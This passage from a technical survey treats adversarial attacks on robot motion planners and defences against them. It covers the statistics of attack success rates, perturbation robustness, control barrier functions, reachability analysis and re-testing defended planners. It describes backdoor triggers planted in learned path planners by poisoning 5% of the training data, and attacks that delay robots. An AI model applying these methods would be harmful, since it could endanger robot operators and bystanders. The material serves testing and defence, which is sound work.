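[ q + z²/(2n) ± z √( q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

With q = 0.10 and n = 100, the numerator is 0.119 ± 0.062 and the denominator is 1.038, so the interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. The interval is not symmetric around 10% because a success rate can't fall below zero.

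| Observed successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1.8%–40.4% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5.5%–17.4% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 8.3%–12.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 43.9%–100% |

A tester needs ten times as many trials to make the interval about a third as wide. The last row matters for tests on real robots, where three runs per condition are common. Even if an attack succeeds in all three runs, its true success rate could be below half.

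The formula assumes independent trials. A hundred runs with the same boxes in the same place give a lot of information about that arrangement but almost none about others. To estimate a failure rate for a whole building, the tester needs to run trials in different parts of it.

### Small changes to the configuration

An obstacle that causes a failure at one exact position may be harmless a centimetre away. To check, the tester can shift the obstacle in random directions by one, two, five and ten centimetres, with perhaps 20 trials at each distance, and record how many trials still fail. The distance at which half of them still fail is a useful summary.

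Sadeghi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the harmful perception errors that their search had found. They randomly hid or restored some detections and added random errors to the vehicles' positions, increasing the strength of these changes step by step. They averaged the results over ten random variations and all scenarios. The share of runs that still broke a driving rule fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. Each harmful set of errors therefore had many harmless neighbours of similar perception quality.

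The harmful errors depended on precise timing, which may explain why they were so fragile. In the left-turn scenario, one harmful sequence consisted of a single missed detection out of 384 and position errors averaging 12 centimetres. The search had concentrated the errors around the time when the two cars came close. In some cases, it shifted a vehicle's reported position a little further at each step, which misled the software that tracks vehicles over time. Random noise would easily disrupt such a sequence.

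Yet each error sequence was more likely, under the statistical model of the detector, than at least 95% of the real error sequences used for comparison. Failures can still be rare because their probability depends on how many sequences cause a collision as well as how likely each one is. If the harmful sequences fill only a tiny region, random sampling will hardly ever find one, even if every sequence in the region looks typical.

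### What a rare failure means

A small failure region is hard for an adversary to exploit. Suppose the planner fails only if the centre of a box lies within a particular square 1 cm wide. If the adversary aims for the middle of the square and the placement error has a standard deviation of 5 cm in each direction, the attack succeeds about 0.6% of the time. With a square 10 cm wide, it succeeds 47% of the time. The size of the failure region relative to the placement error matters more than how badly the planner fails at the worst point.

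A moving adversary gets more attempts than a fixed box. Against a drone that plans four times a second, attempts that each succeed 0.6% of the time would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once within two minutes if they were independent. They aren't fully independent, and the harmful position changes as the target moves. Still, a robot that stays close to the target may be able to cause a failure that requires more precise placement than a box on the floor can achieve.

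A safety engineer has to consider how often the planner runs. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying for an hour a day with four plans a second, computes 14.4 million plans daily. A failure that occurs on average once in ten million plans would happen about 1.4 times a day. Most of these failures might be harmless because the next plan comes a quarter of a second later, but the engineer can't dismiss them just because none appeared in 100 random trials.

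Sadeghi and colleagues argue that finding a failure and estimating its probability are separate tasks. Their search finds harmful errors but does not measure how often they occur. Random sampling estimates a rate, but the quality of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the error model. They recommend adding a worst-case search to ordinary testing because the failures it finds can reveal a weakness in the planner's algorithm. A failure that disappears after a one-centimetre shift may have the same cause as a much larger failure region elsewhere, so its cause is worth tracing before the failure is discarded.

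### A second planner and a real robot

If a second planner finds a safe path through the same configuration, the task was feasible and the first planner was at fault. If the second planner also fails, either the configuration exposes a weakness that both planners share or no safe path exists. The second planner should come from a different family. The three planners that Tang and colleagues tested on their robot arm were all sampling-based, so they could all have missed the same narrow gap.

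For an optimisation-based planner, the tester can also vary the initial guess and the weights. If a failure disappears with a different initial guess, the planner was probably stuck in a local minimum, and restarts may be enough to fix it.

Trials on a real robot come last because they cost the most and can cause damage. Each earlier stage should remove configurations whose failures depend on a simplification in the simulator. For example, the simplified simulator in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* assumes that the drone flies in a straight line during each tenth of a second and never exceeds three metres a second. Its developers confirm every predicted failure in the full simulator. Even so, when Shrinah and colleagues rescored the tool's 2025 tests, only 24 of 57 were critical on average over repeated flights.

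A configuration is suitable for a hardware trial if it still causes the failure in simulation when the obstacles are shifted by more than the tester's placement error. Simple arrangements also help. Khatiri and colleagues note that tests with only two boxes are more realistic and easier to set up in the real world. If the robot avoids the obstacles in the trial, the tester should compare its recorded path with the simulated one before concluding that the failure was an artefact of the simulation, because the robot may have entered the scene at a different speed or angle.

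### Checklist for reading a published attack

- What could the adversary see, and how many times could it run the planner?
- Did a safe path exist in the failed trials, given the robot's speed and braking distance?
- How often did the planner fail without the adversary, and with the same obstacles placed at random?
- Did all the methods have the same number of trials, including those used for training and tuning?
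- Do the failure rates come from fresh runs, or from the runs that the search used to choose its configurations?
- How many independent trials support each rate, and how wide is the 95% interval?
- How far can an obstacle move before the failure disappears?
- Did the same configuration defeat a planner from a different family?
- Did the attack work on a real robot, and in how many of how many attempts?

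## Defending a planner and testing the defence

Researchers have published many attacks on motion planners but have tested few defences. Vemprala and Kapoor tested one defence, a higher weight on the collision term, against their own moving adversary. Szvoren and colleagues did not test any. Most of the other defences below are proposals, or methods that researchers developed for clutter or faulty sensors but never tested against an adversary that searches for failures.

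### Changing how the planner finds a path

A higher collision weight makes the planner keep further away from obstacles, so a trajectory that the adversary squeezes is less likely to hit one. Raising the weight increased the target's success under attack from 10–16% to 44–53%. The drawback is slower planning. Vemprala and Kapoor note that a planner tuned to cope better with moving obstacles usually needs more iterations.

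The trajectory with one free waypoint shows why. When an obstacle with a reach of one metre sits half a metre off the midpoint, doubling the weight from 5 to 10 moves the waypoint from 95 to 98 centimetres from the obstacle's centre and raises the condition number from 21 to 41. The planner gains a little clearance, but an adversary that only wants to slow the solver can do so more easily.

Starting the solver from several initial guesses can help it avoid poor local minima. A planner could try one trajectory to the left of an obstacle, one to the right and one over the top, then keep the best result. If each start failed independently 30% of the time, all three would fail only 2.7% of the time, but in practice the failures are related because all the starts face the same obstacles. Choosing the guess well seems to matter more than restarting at random, judging by Zhou, Gao and colleagues'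 work with collision-free guide paths, though they didn't test these paths against an adversary. Three starts also take three times as long unless the robot can run them in parallel.

Vemprala and Kapoor suggest planning without iteration, either by choosing from a library of ready-made movements, called motion primitives, or by using a neural network, but they tested neither idea. A planner with 500 primitives would check each one for collisions and pick the safe one with the lowest objective value. If each check takes 20 microseconds, checking all 500 takes 10 milliseconds wherever the obstacles are, so an adversary cannot slow the planner by raising a condition number.

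The weakness of primitives is that they are coarse. If they are spaced five degrees apart, neighbouring ones are about 17 centimetres apart two metres ahead, and a gap only slightly wider than the robot may lie between them. An adversary would look for obstacle positions that block every primitive but leave a safe path that the library doesn't contain.

A neural network also has no solver for an adversary to slow down, but the boxes Tang and colleagues used stopped learned policies too, so blocked space remains a problem. Tampering with a learned planner's training can also make it fail.

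### Hidden triggers in learned planners

In *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2024) showed how such tampering could work on two learned planners: RRT with a neural network that proposes the next sample, and A* with a network that guides the search. Each tampered planner works normally until a small pattern, the trigger, appears on its map. It then returns a path that keeps the robot in a chosen area, leads it to the wrong place, or sends it back and forth between two distant regions to waste energy.

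An attacker who controls the training can add a term to the training objective that rewards the unwanted path when the trigger is present. An attacker who can only contribute data can add examples that pair the trigger with such paths, and 5% of the training data was enough. On maps the planners had not seen, the trigger worked in 94% to 99% of cases on average, depending on the planner, the data and the method. Without the trigger, the tampered planners' paths were at most about 3% longer on average, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the tampering.

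This attack needs access to the training data or the model, which the adversaries in the earlier sections don't have. Once the trigger is built into the model, the adversary only has to put a small object in the right spot, without any observations or search. A tester who moves ordinary obstacles around would find the trigger only by happening on both the pattern and its position.

Xiong and Jagannathan tested two defences. After the first, further training on clean data, the trigger still caused the hidden behaviour in 85% to 92% of cases. The second, trigger inversion, uses the network's gradients to search for a small pattern that makes the planner behave in a specified harmful way. It recovered clear patterns from the tampered planners and none from clean ones, but the tester had to know the hidden behaviour already, because searching for the wrong one produced no recognisable pattern.

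A collision check wouldn't catch these paths, because Xiong and Jagannathan also trained the hidden behaviour to avoid obstacles. An untested alternative is to check that the path ends at the goal and isn't much longer than one from a conventional planner. This would catch a robot that stays trapped or goes back and forth, but it would lose some of the speed that makes learned planners attractive.

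### A stopping manoeuvre checked in advance

A robot with a hard planning deadline needs a safe fallback when its planner misses that deadline. One option is to end every trajectory with a stop and check that stop for collisions before the robot starts to follow the trajectory. In each round, the planner looks for a new trajectory that also ends in a checked stop. If it doesn't find one in time, the robot continues on the old trajectory and, if necessary, stops at the end of it. The adversary can still make a plan late or unusable, but this no longer causes a crash.

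This limits the robot's speed. A drone that flies at three metres a second, replans every 0.25 seconds and brakes at three metres a second squared travels 0.75 metres between plans and needs another 1.5 metres to stop, so it has to verify that the next 2.25 metres are free. If it can sense only one metre ahead, it has to slow to about 1.8 metres a second.

Checking for a safe stop might have changed Vemprala and Kapoor's results a great deal. Most of the failures under attack were collisions with fixed obstacles that the target knew about, so a stop that was safe when the planner checked it would have stayed safe. If the target had been able to brake, it could in principle have stopped before nearly all of those collisions. Nobody appears to have tested this. Collisions with the adversary would be harder to prevent, because the adversary can move into the stopping path after the check.

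This defence is easiest for a robot arm that plans before it moves, like the one in Tang and colleagues' hardware trial, because the arm is already at rest when the planner fails.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits the robot's commands continuously, whatever path the planner has chosen. It is a function h of the robot's state x that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. In every safe state, the robot must have some command available that satisfies

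dh/dt ≥ −γ h(x),

where γ is a positive constant. The robot may use up its safety margin h, but more and more slowly as the margin shrinks. If the condition always holds, h can't fall faster than an exponential decay and never becomes negative. A filter between the planner and the motors lets a command through if it meets the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does.

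Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall at speed v. The wall is at distance d, and the robot can brake at up to b. A natural choice for h is the distance left over after an emergency stop,

h = d − v²/(2b).

If the robot's acceleration is a, then h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), and the condition becomes

a ≤ b (γh/v − 1).

For v = 3 metres a second, b = 3 metres a second squared and γ = 1 per second, the limits are:

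| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m | 6 m | 3 m/s² |
| 4.5 m | 3 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 2.5 m | 1 m | −2 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0 m | −3 m/s² (full braking) |

The planner can fail in any way it likes without driving the robot into the wall, because the filter brakes regardless of the plan.

This version gives no guarantee against an obstacle that approaches. If an adversary can move at up to w, it may cover a distance of wv/b while the robot brakes, so the margin has to be

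h = d − v²/(2b) − wv/b.

With w = 3 metres a second, the robot has to start full braking 4.5 metres from the adversary instead of 1.5. Even then, this guarantees only that the robot has stopped before any contact, because a stationary robot can't prevent an adversary from ramming it.

Vemprala and Kapoor mention barrier certificates among the methods for worst-case safety, and leave attacks on planners with certifiable safety to future work. Szvoren and colleagues describe a study by Cavorsi and colleagues that uses barrier functions to help a team of robots withstand adversaries, but the method still had to trade resilience against safe navigation.

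### Reachability analysis

Engineers usually have to find a suitable h for each robot, and a cautious choice makes the robot slower than necessary. Reachability analysis instead computes the unsafe set, which contains every state from which the robot isn't guaranteed to avoid a collision. It models the encounter as a game in which the adversary makes the worst movement its speed allows and the robot responds as well as it can. The planner can act freely outside the unsafe set, and a backup controller takes over at its edge.

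For the robot that can only brake in a straight line, the dangerous set is every state where d < v²/(2b) + wv/b, the same limit as before. The method is more useful when the robot can also swerve, because a simple formula may not identify the states that still allow an escape.

The computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. Describing the relative position and velocity of two robots in a plane takes four numbers, and a grid with 50 values for each has 6.25 million points. In three-dimensional space, it takes six numbers, and the grid has about 15.6 billion points. Engineers therefore do most of the computation in advance, often with a simplified model of the robot.

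Vemprala and Kapoor also mention reachability analysis but didn't test it. Both methods depend on a correct limit for the adversary's speed and on seeing the obstacle in time, so neither is enough on its own against a blind-spot attack.

### Obstacles that may be false or missing

An adversary that can tamper with sensors may add false obstacles to what the robot perceives or remove real ones. False obstacles can surround a robot that believes all of them, but a robot that ignores doubtful obstacles may hit a real one. *Path Planning under Malicious Injections and Removals of Perceived Obstacles* (Banfi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the planner a probability that each group of obstacles exists and lets it take any path whose total chance of collision stays below a chosen limit.

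If two identical front sensors disagree about an obstacle, the software can create two scenarios, one with the obstacle and one without, each with a probability of 50%. In one test scene, the robot's way out led through an obstacle that had only a 15% probability of existing. A planner that treated all obstacles as real would have found no path. With the limit on collision risk set at 25%, a version of RRT found a path in 85% of runs and a version of A* in 91%, with an actual collision risk of about 16%.

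That is a high risk to accept for a robot near people. A limit of 10% would have forced the robot to stay where it was, so the choice of limit determines whether the adversary has a chance of causing a collision or is certain to cause a delay.

The risk of a path can't be found by adding up the risk of each step, because the risk of a step depends on which doubtful obstacles the path has already crossed. For example, two reported obstacles may each have a 15% chance of being real. If one compromised sensor reports both, and they are either both real or both false, driving through both carries a risk of 15%. If they are independent, the risk is 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%. Banfi and colleagues proved that this dependence makes even a simple grid version of the problem NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

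Their planner estimates the risk by sampling possible versions of the scene and counting how often the path hits something. It uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With a risk limit of 25%, it needs at least 110 samples to accept a path. Average planning times still ranged from about 21 to 115 seconds, which is too slow for a moving robot, and all the obstacles were static. The code was a prototype written partly in Python, so a better implementation would be faster.

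The guarantee also depends on the probabilities, so an adversary that makes a real obstacle look doubtful can get the robot to drive through it. Banfi and colleagues also trust the robot's stored map, but Szvoren and colleagues' adversary writes its false obstacle directly into the cost map. To defend against that attack, the robot would first have to compare the map with what its sensors detect.

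### Why a safe robot can still arrive late

Stops and barriers turn collisions into delays. This is much better for a person in the robot's way, but an adversary whose goal is delay may still succeed completely.

When the drone uses the barrier for a moving adversary, the adversary can delay it with little effort. Suppose the adversary stays two metres ahead of the drone and could turn back at three metres a second. To be sure of stopping in time, the drone can fly at only about 1.6 metres a second instead of three. A 100-metre flight then takes 63 seconds instead of 33, without any contact or near miss.

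Ordinary clutter can also keep a robot from reaching its goal without causing a collision. *Self-Evolutionary Replanning for Failure-Aware Motion Planning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) included ORCA, an established collision-avoidance method, in simulated tests with 300 cluttered scenes. ORCA never collided, so a test that counted only collisions would have ranked it first. But the robot reached its goal in only 46% of the scenes with 30 obstacles, 29% of those with 40 and 10% of those with 50.

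A robot can limit the delay by backing away after a set time to try another route, if there is one, or by calling an operator, if one is available. Changing the surroundings may help more than changing the planner. For example, a second aisle between two parts of a warehouse would remove much of the effect of Szvoren and colleagues' false obstacle. Tang and colleagues suggest using their heatmap as a diagnostic tool, and the owner of a robot arm could use it to decide which space to keep clear.

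Delays are also harder to notice than crashes. Szvoren and colleagues designed their attack to delay the robot rather than immobilise it, partly because defensive systems are less likely to detect a delay. A fleet operator could look for delays by comparing each trip's duration with those of earlier trips on the same route.

### Making the robot harder to learn

An adversary that fits a surrogate model relies on the robot reacting similarly each time. The planner can make those reactions less consistent by choosing at random among several safe trajectories that score similarly. If this raises the standard deviation of the robot's observed turn from 0.05 to 0.30 radians, the adversary must average 36 observations of the same situation to match the precision that one observation gave before. An adversary that can't repeat a situation may never collect that many.

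Randomness works as a defence only against attacks that learn, so it does not stop Vemprala and Kapoor's formula or Tang and colleagues' heatmap. No published test seems to show how much it would hinder attacks that do learn.

People nearby also learn from the robot's movements. If a delivery robot always passes on the right, a pedestrian can step aside when it is still five metres away, but if the side is random, the pedestrian has to wait until the robot turns, perhaps at two metres. At a closing speed of 2.5 metres a second, that leaves 0.8 seconds to react instead of two. Visible randomness could therefore cause more accidents than it prevents in crowded places where attacks are rare. A robot could instead vary its route between trips, or make random choices only when nobody is close. Either would give up some protection, since an adversary can pose as a bystander.

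A robot could also detect an adversary that follows its turns, as Vemprala and Kapoor's does, by making small random turns and recording whether a nearby object follows. If a harmless object moved left or right at random, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten turns in a row.

Real people don't move at random, though. Two people who meet in a corridor often step to the same side several times, and a curious child may follow a robot for minutes. Even at the ideal false-alarm rate, if only one encounter in 10,000 is hostile, the robot would raise about ten false alarms for each real adversary. The attack may also succeed before the ten test turns are over. A careful adversary could react late or only occasionally, though this would make the attack less effective. The alarm is safest if it triggers something harmless, such as a message to an operator or a wider margin.

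### Learning from failures

A developer who has found harmful configurations can use them to improve the planner. For an optimisation-based planner, this usually means retuning the weights and the initial guess. For a learned planner, it means adding the failures to the training data, along with examples of good paths. The planner may learn to handle only these scenes, so the developer should hold back some failures for testing.

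Fixing one weakness can also cause errors elsewhere. Szvoren and colleagues cite a study of two neural controllers in which Lechner and colleagues found that adversarial training, which uses deliberately harmful inputs, can introduce new errors. Lechner and colleagues later narrowed the gap between accuracy and robustness. Both studies concern learned controllers, so retuning a conventional planner may cause different problems.

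A robot can also adapt while working. After a failure, Li, Han and colleagues' system, SERP, changes planner settings such as how closely the robot follows its reference path and how much distance it keeps from obstacles. The robot first returns to an earlier safe position. SERP then calculates which small changes to the settings should reduce the error, and the robot tries again. If several attempts bring little improvement, a model that processes images and text examines the recent attempts and revises both the settings and the weights SERP uses to judge an attempt.

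The table shows how often a simulated robot reached its goal, with 100 scenes for each number of obstacles. DiffTune adapts only by small calculated changes, and NeuPAN doesn't adapt.

| Obstacles | NeuPAN | DiffTune | SERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| 40 | 56% | 76% | 91% |
| 50 | 43% | 60% | 87% |

With 50 obstacles, SERP also had a collision rate of 5%, compared with 35% for DiffTune, but its average run took 49 seconds instead of 40. In a separate set of 100 scenes with 50 obstacles, SERP succeeded 94% of the time, seven points higher than in the first set. The choice of scenes can cause a difference of that size, but SERP's lead over DiffTune is much larger. When Li, Han and colleagues removed the image-and-text model in the second set, success fell to 74%.

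A fuller version of SERP stores past recoveries, generates several new settings and tests them in a simple simulator before the robot moves. In 300 indoor scenes, it succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the simpler version and 77.0% for DiffTune. Li, Han and colleagues kept only scenes with a feasible route near the original path, so infeasible tasks don't explain the failures. The extra steps were slow, and runs averaged 75 seconds, compared with 49 for DiffTune.

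The version of SERP without memory was tested on a real car-like robot at an almost closed door. The robot got through in all three trials with SERP and in none of the three without it. In the trial described in detail, SERP took less than three seconds to compute new settings. That is acceptable for a robot waiting at a door but far too slow for a drone with an adversary two metres away.

Nobody searched for scenes that would defeat SERP, and adaptation gives an adversary something new to manipulate. In one simulated passage, SERP let the planner come within 5 centimetres of obstacles, where the limit had been 18. This was reasonable for getting through a narrow gap, but an adversary could create a series of such gaps until the robot accepted a small margin, and then move closer to it. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum distance that the adaptation can't change. SERP also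 relies on the robot being able to return to a safe position after a failure, which a crashed drone can't do.

Long-term memory also creates a risk that an adversary could influence the training data, if a fleet learns from everything its robots encounter. Xiong and Jagannathan's figure of 5% poisoned data doesn't apply directly, because they also controlled the example paths, while an outsider can only arrange obstacles. Still, a developer should review unusual encounters before adding them to the training data.

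### Rerunning the search against the defended planner

A tester has to run the whole search again on the defended planner. Retrying the old harmful configurations is a useful first check, but a weak one, because the defence may only have moved the failure region, just as a different weight or first guess moves the positions where a solver gets stuck.

The adversary in this test should know how the defence works, including the weights, the time limit and the rule for stopping, because an attacker may learn these from open-source code or by watching the robot for long enough. It shouldn't know the random numbers the planner will draw. If the robot always stops in time, a search for collisions will make no progress, so the adversary may need to search for the longest delay instead, which may succeed at once.

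| Defence | What an informed adversary would try | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Higher collision weight | Positions that slow the solver | Iterations and late plans |
| Several first guesses | Positions that trap every guess | Plans that fail from all starts |
| Motion primitives | Gaps that fall between two primitives | Paths that only a slower planner finds |
| Checked stop, barrier function or reachability | Staying just far enough ahead to slow the robot | Arrival time |
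| Allowance for false obstacles | Making a real obstacle look doubtful | Collisions with obstacles rated unlikely |
| Random responses | An attack that needs no model | Failures over many random seeds |
| Detection of a reacting object | Late or occasional reactions | Missed adversaries and false alarms |
| Adaptation after failure | Narrow gaps that teach a smaller margin | Clearance before and after adaptation |

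The search needs a larger budget once the planner has a defence. If a defence cuts the share of harmful configurations from 5% to 0.5%, fifty random trials have a 92% chance of finding at least one failure in the original planner but only a 22% chance in the defended one. A tester who keeps the old budget could easily conclude that the defence is perfect. As with any search, the failure rate of the best attack should be measured on fresh runs.

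The tester can then compare how the old planner and the defended planner each perform under the old attack and the new one. Suppose the old attack defeats the old planner in 90% of flights and the defended planner in 5%, while the new attack defeats the defended planner in 60%. The defence has helped, but far less than the tester would conclude from the old attack alone. Comparing the two planners without an attack shows how much travel time and how many needless stops the defence adds in normal use.
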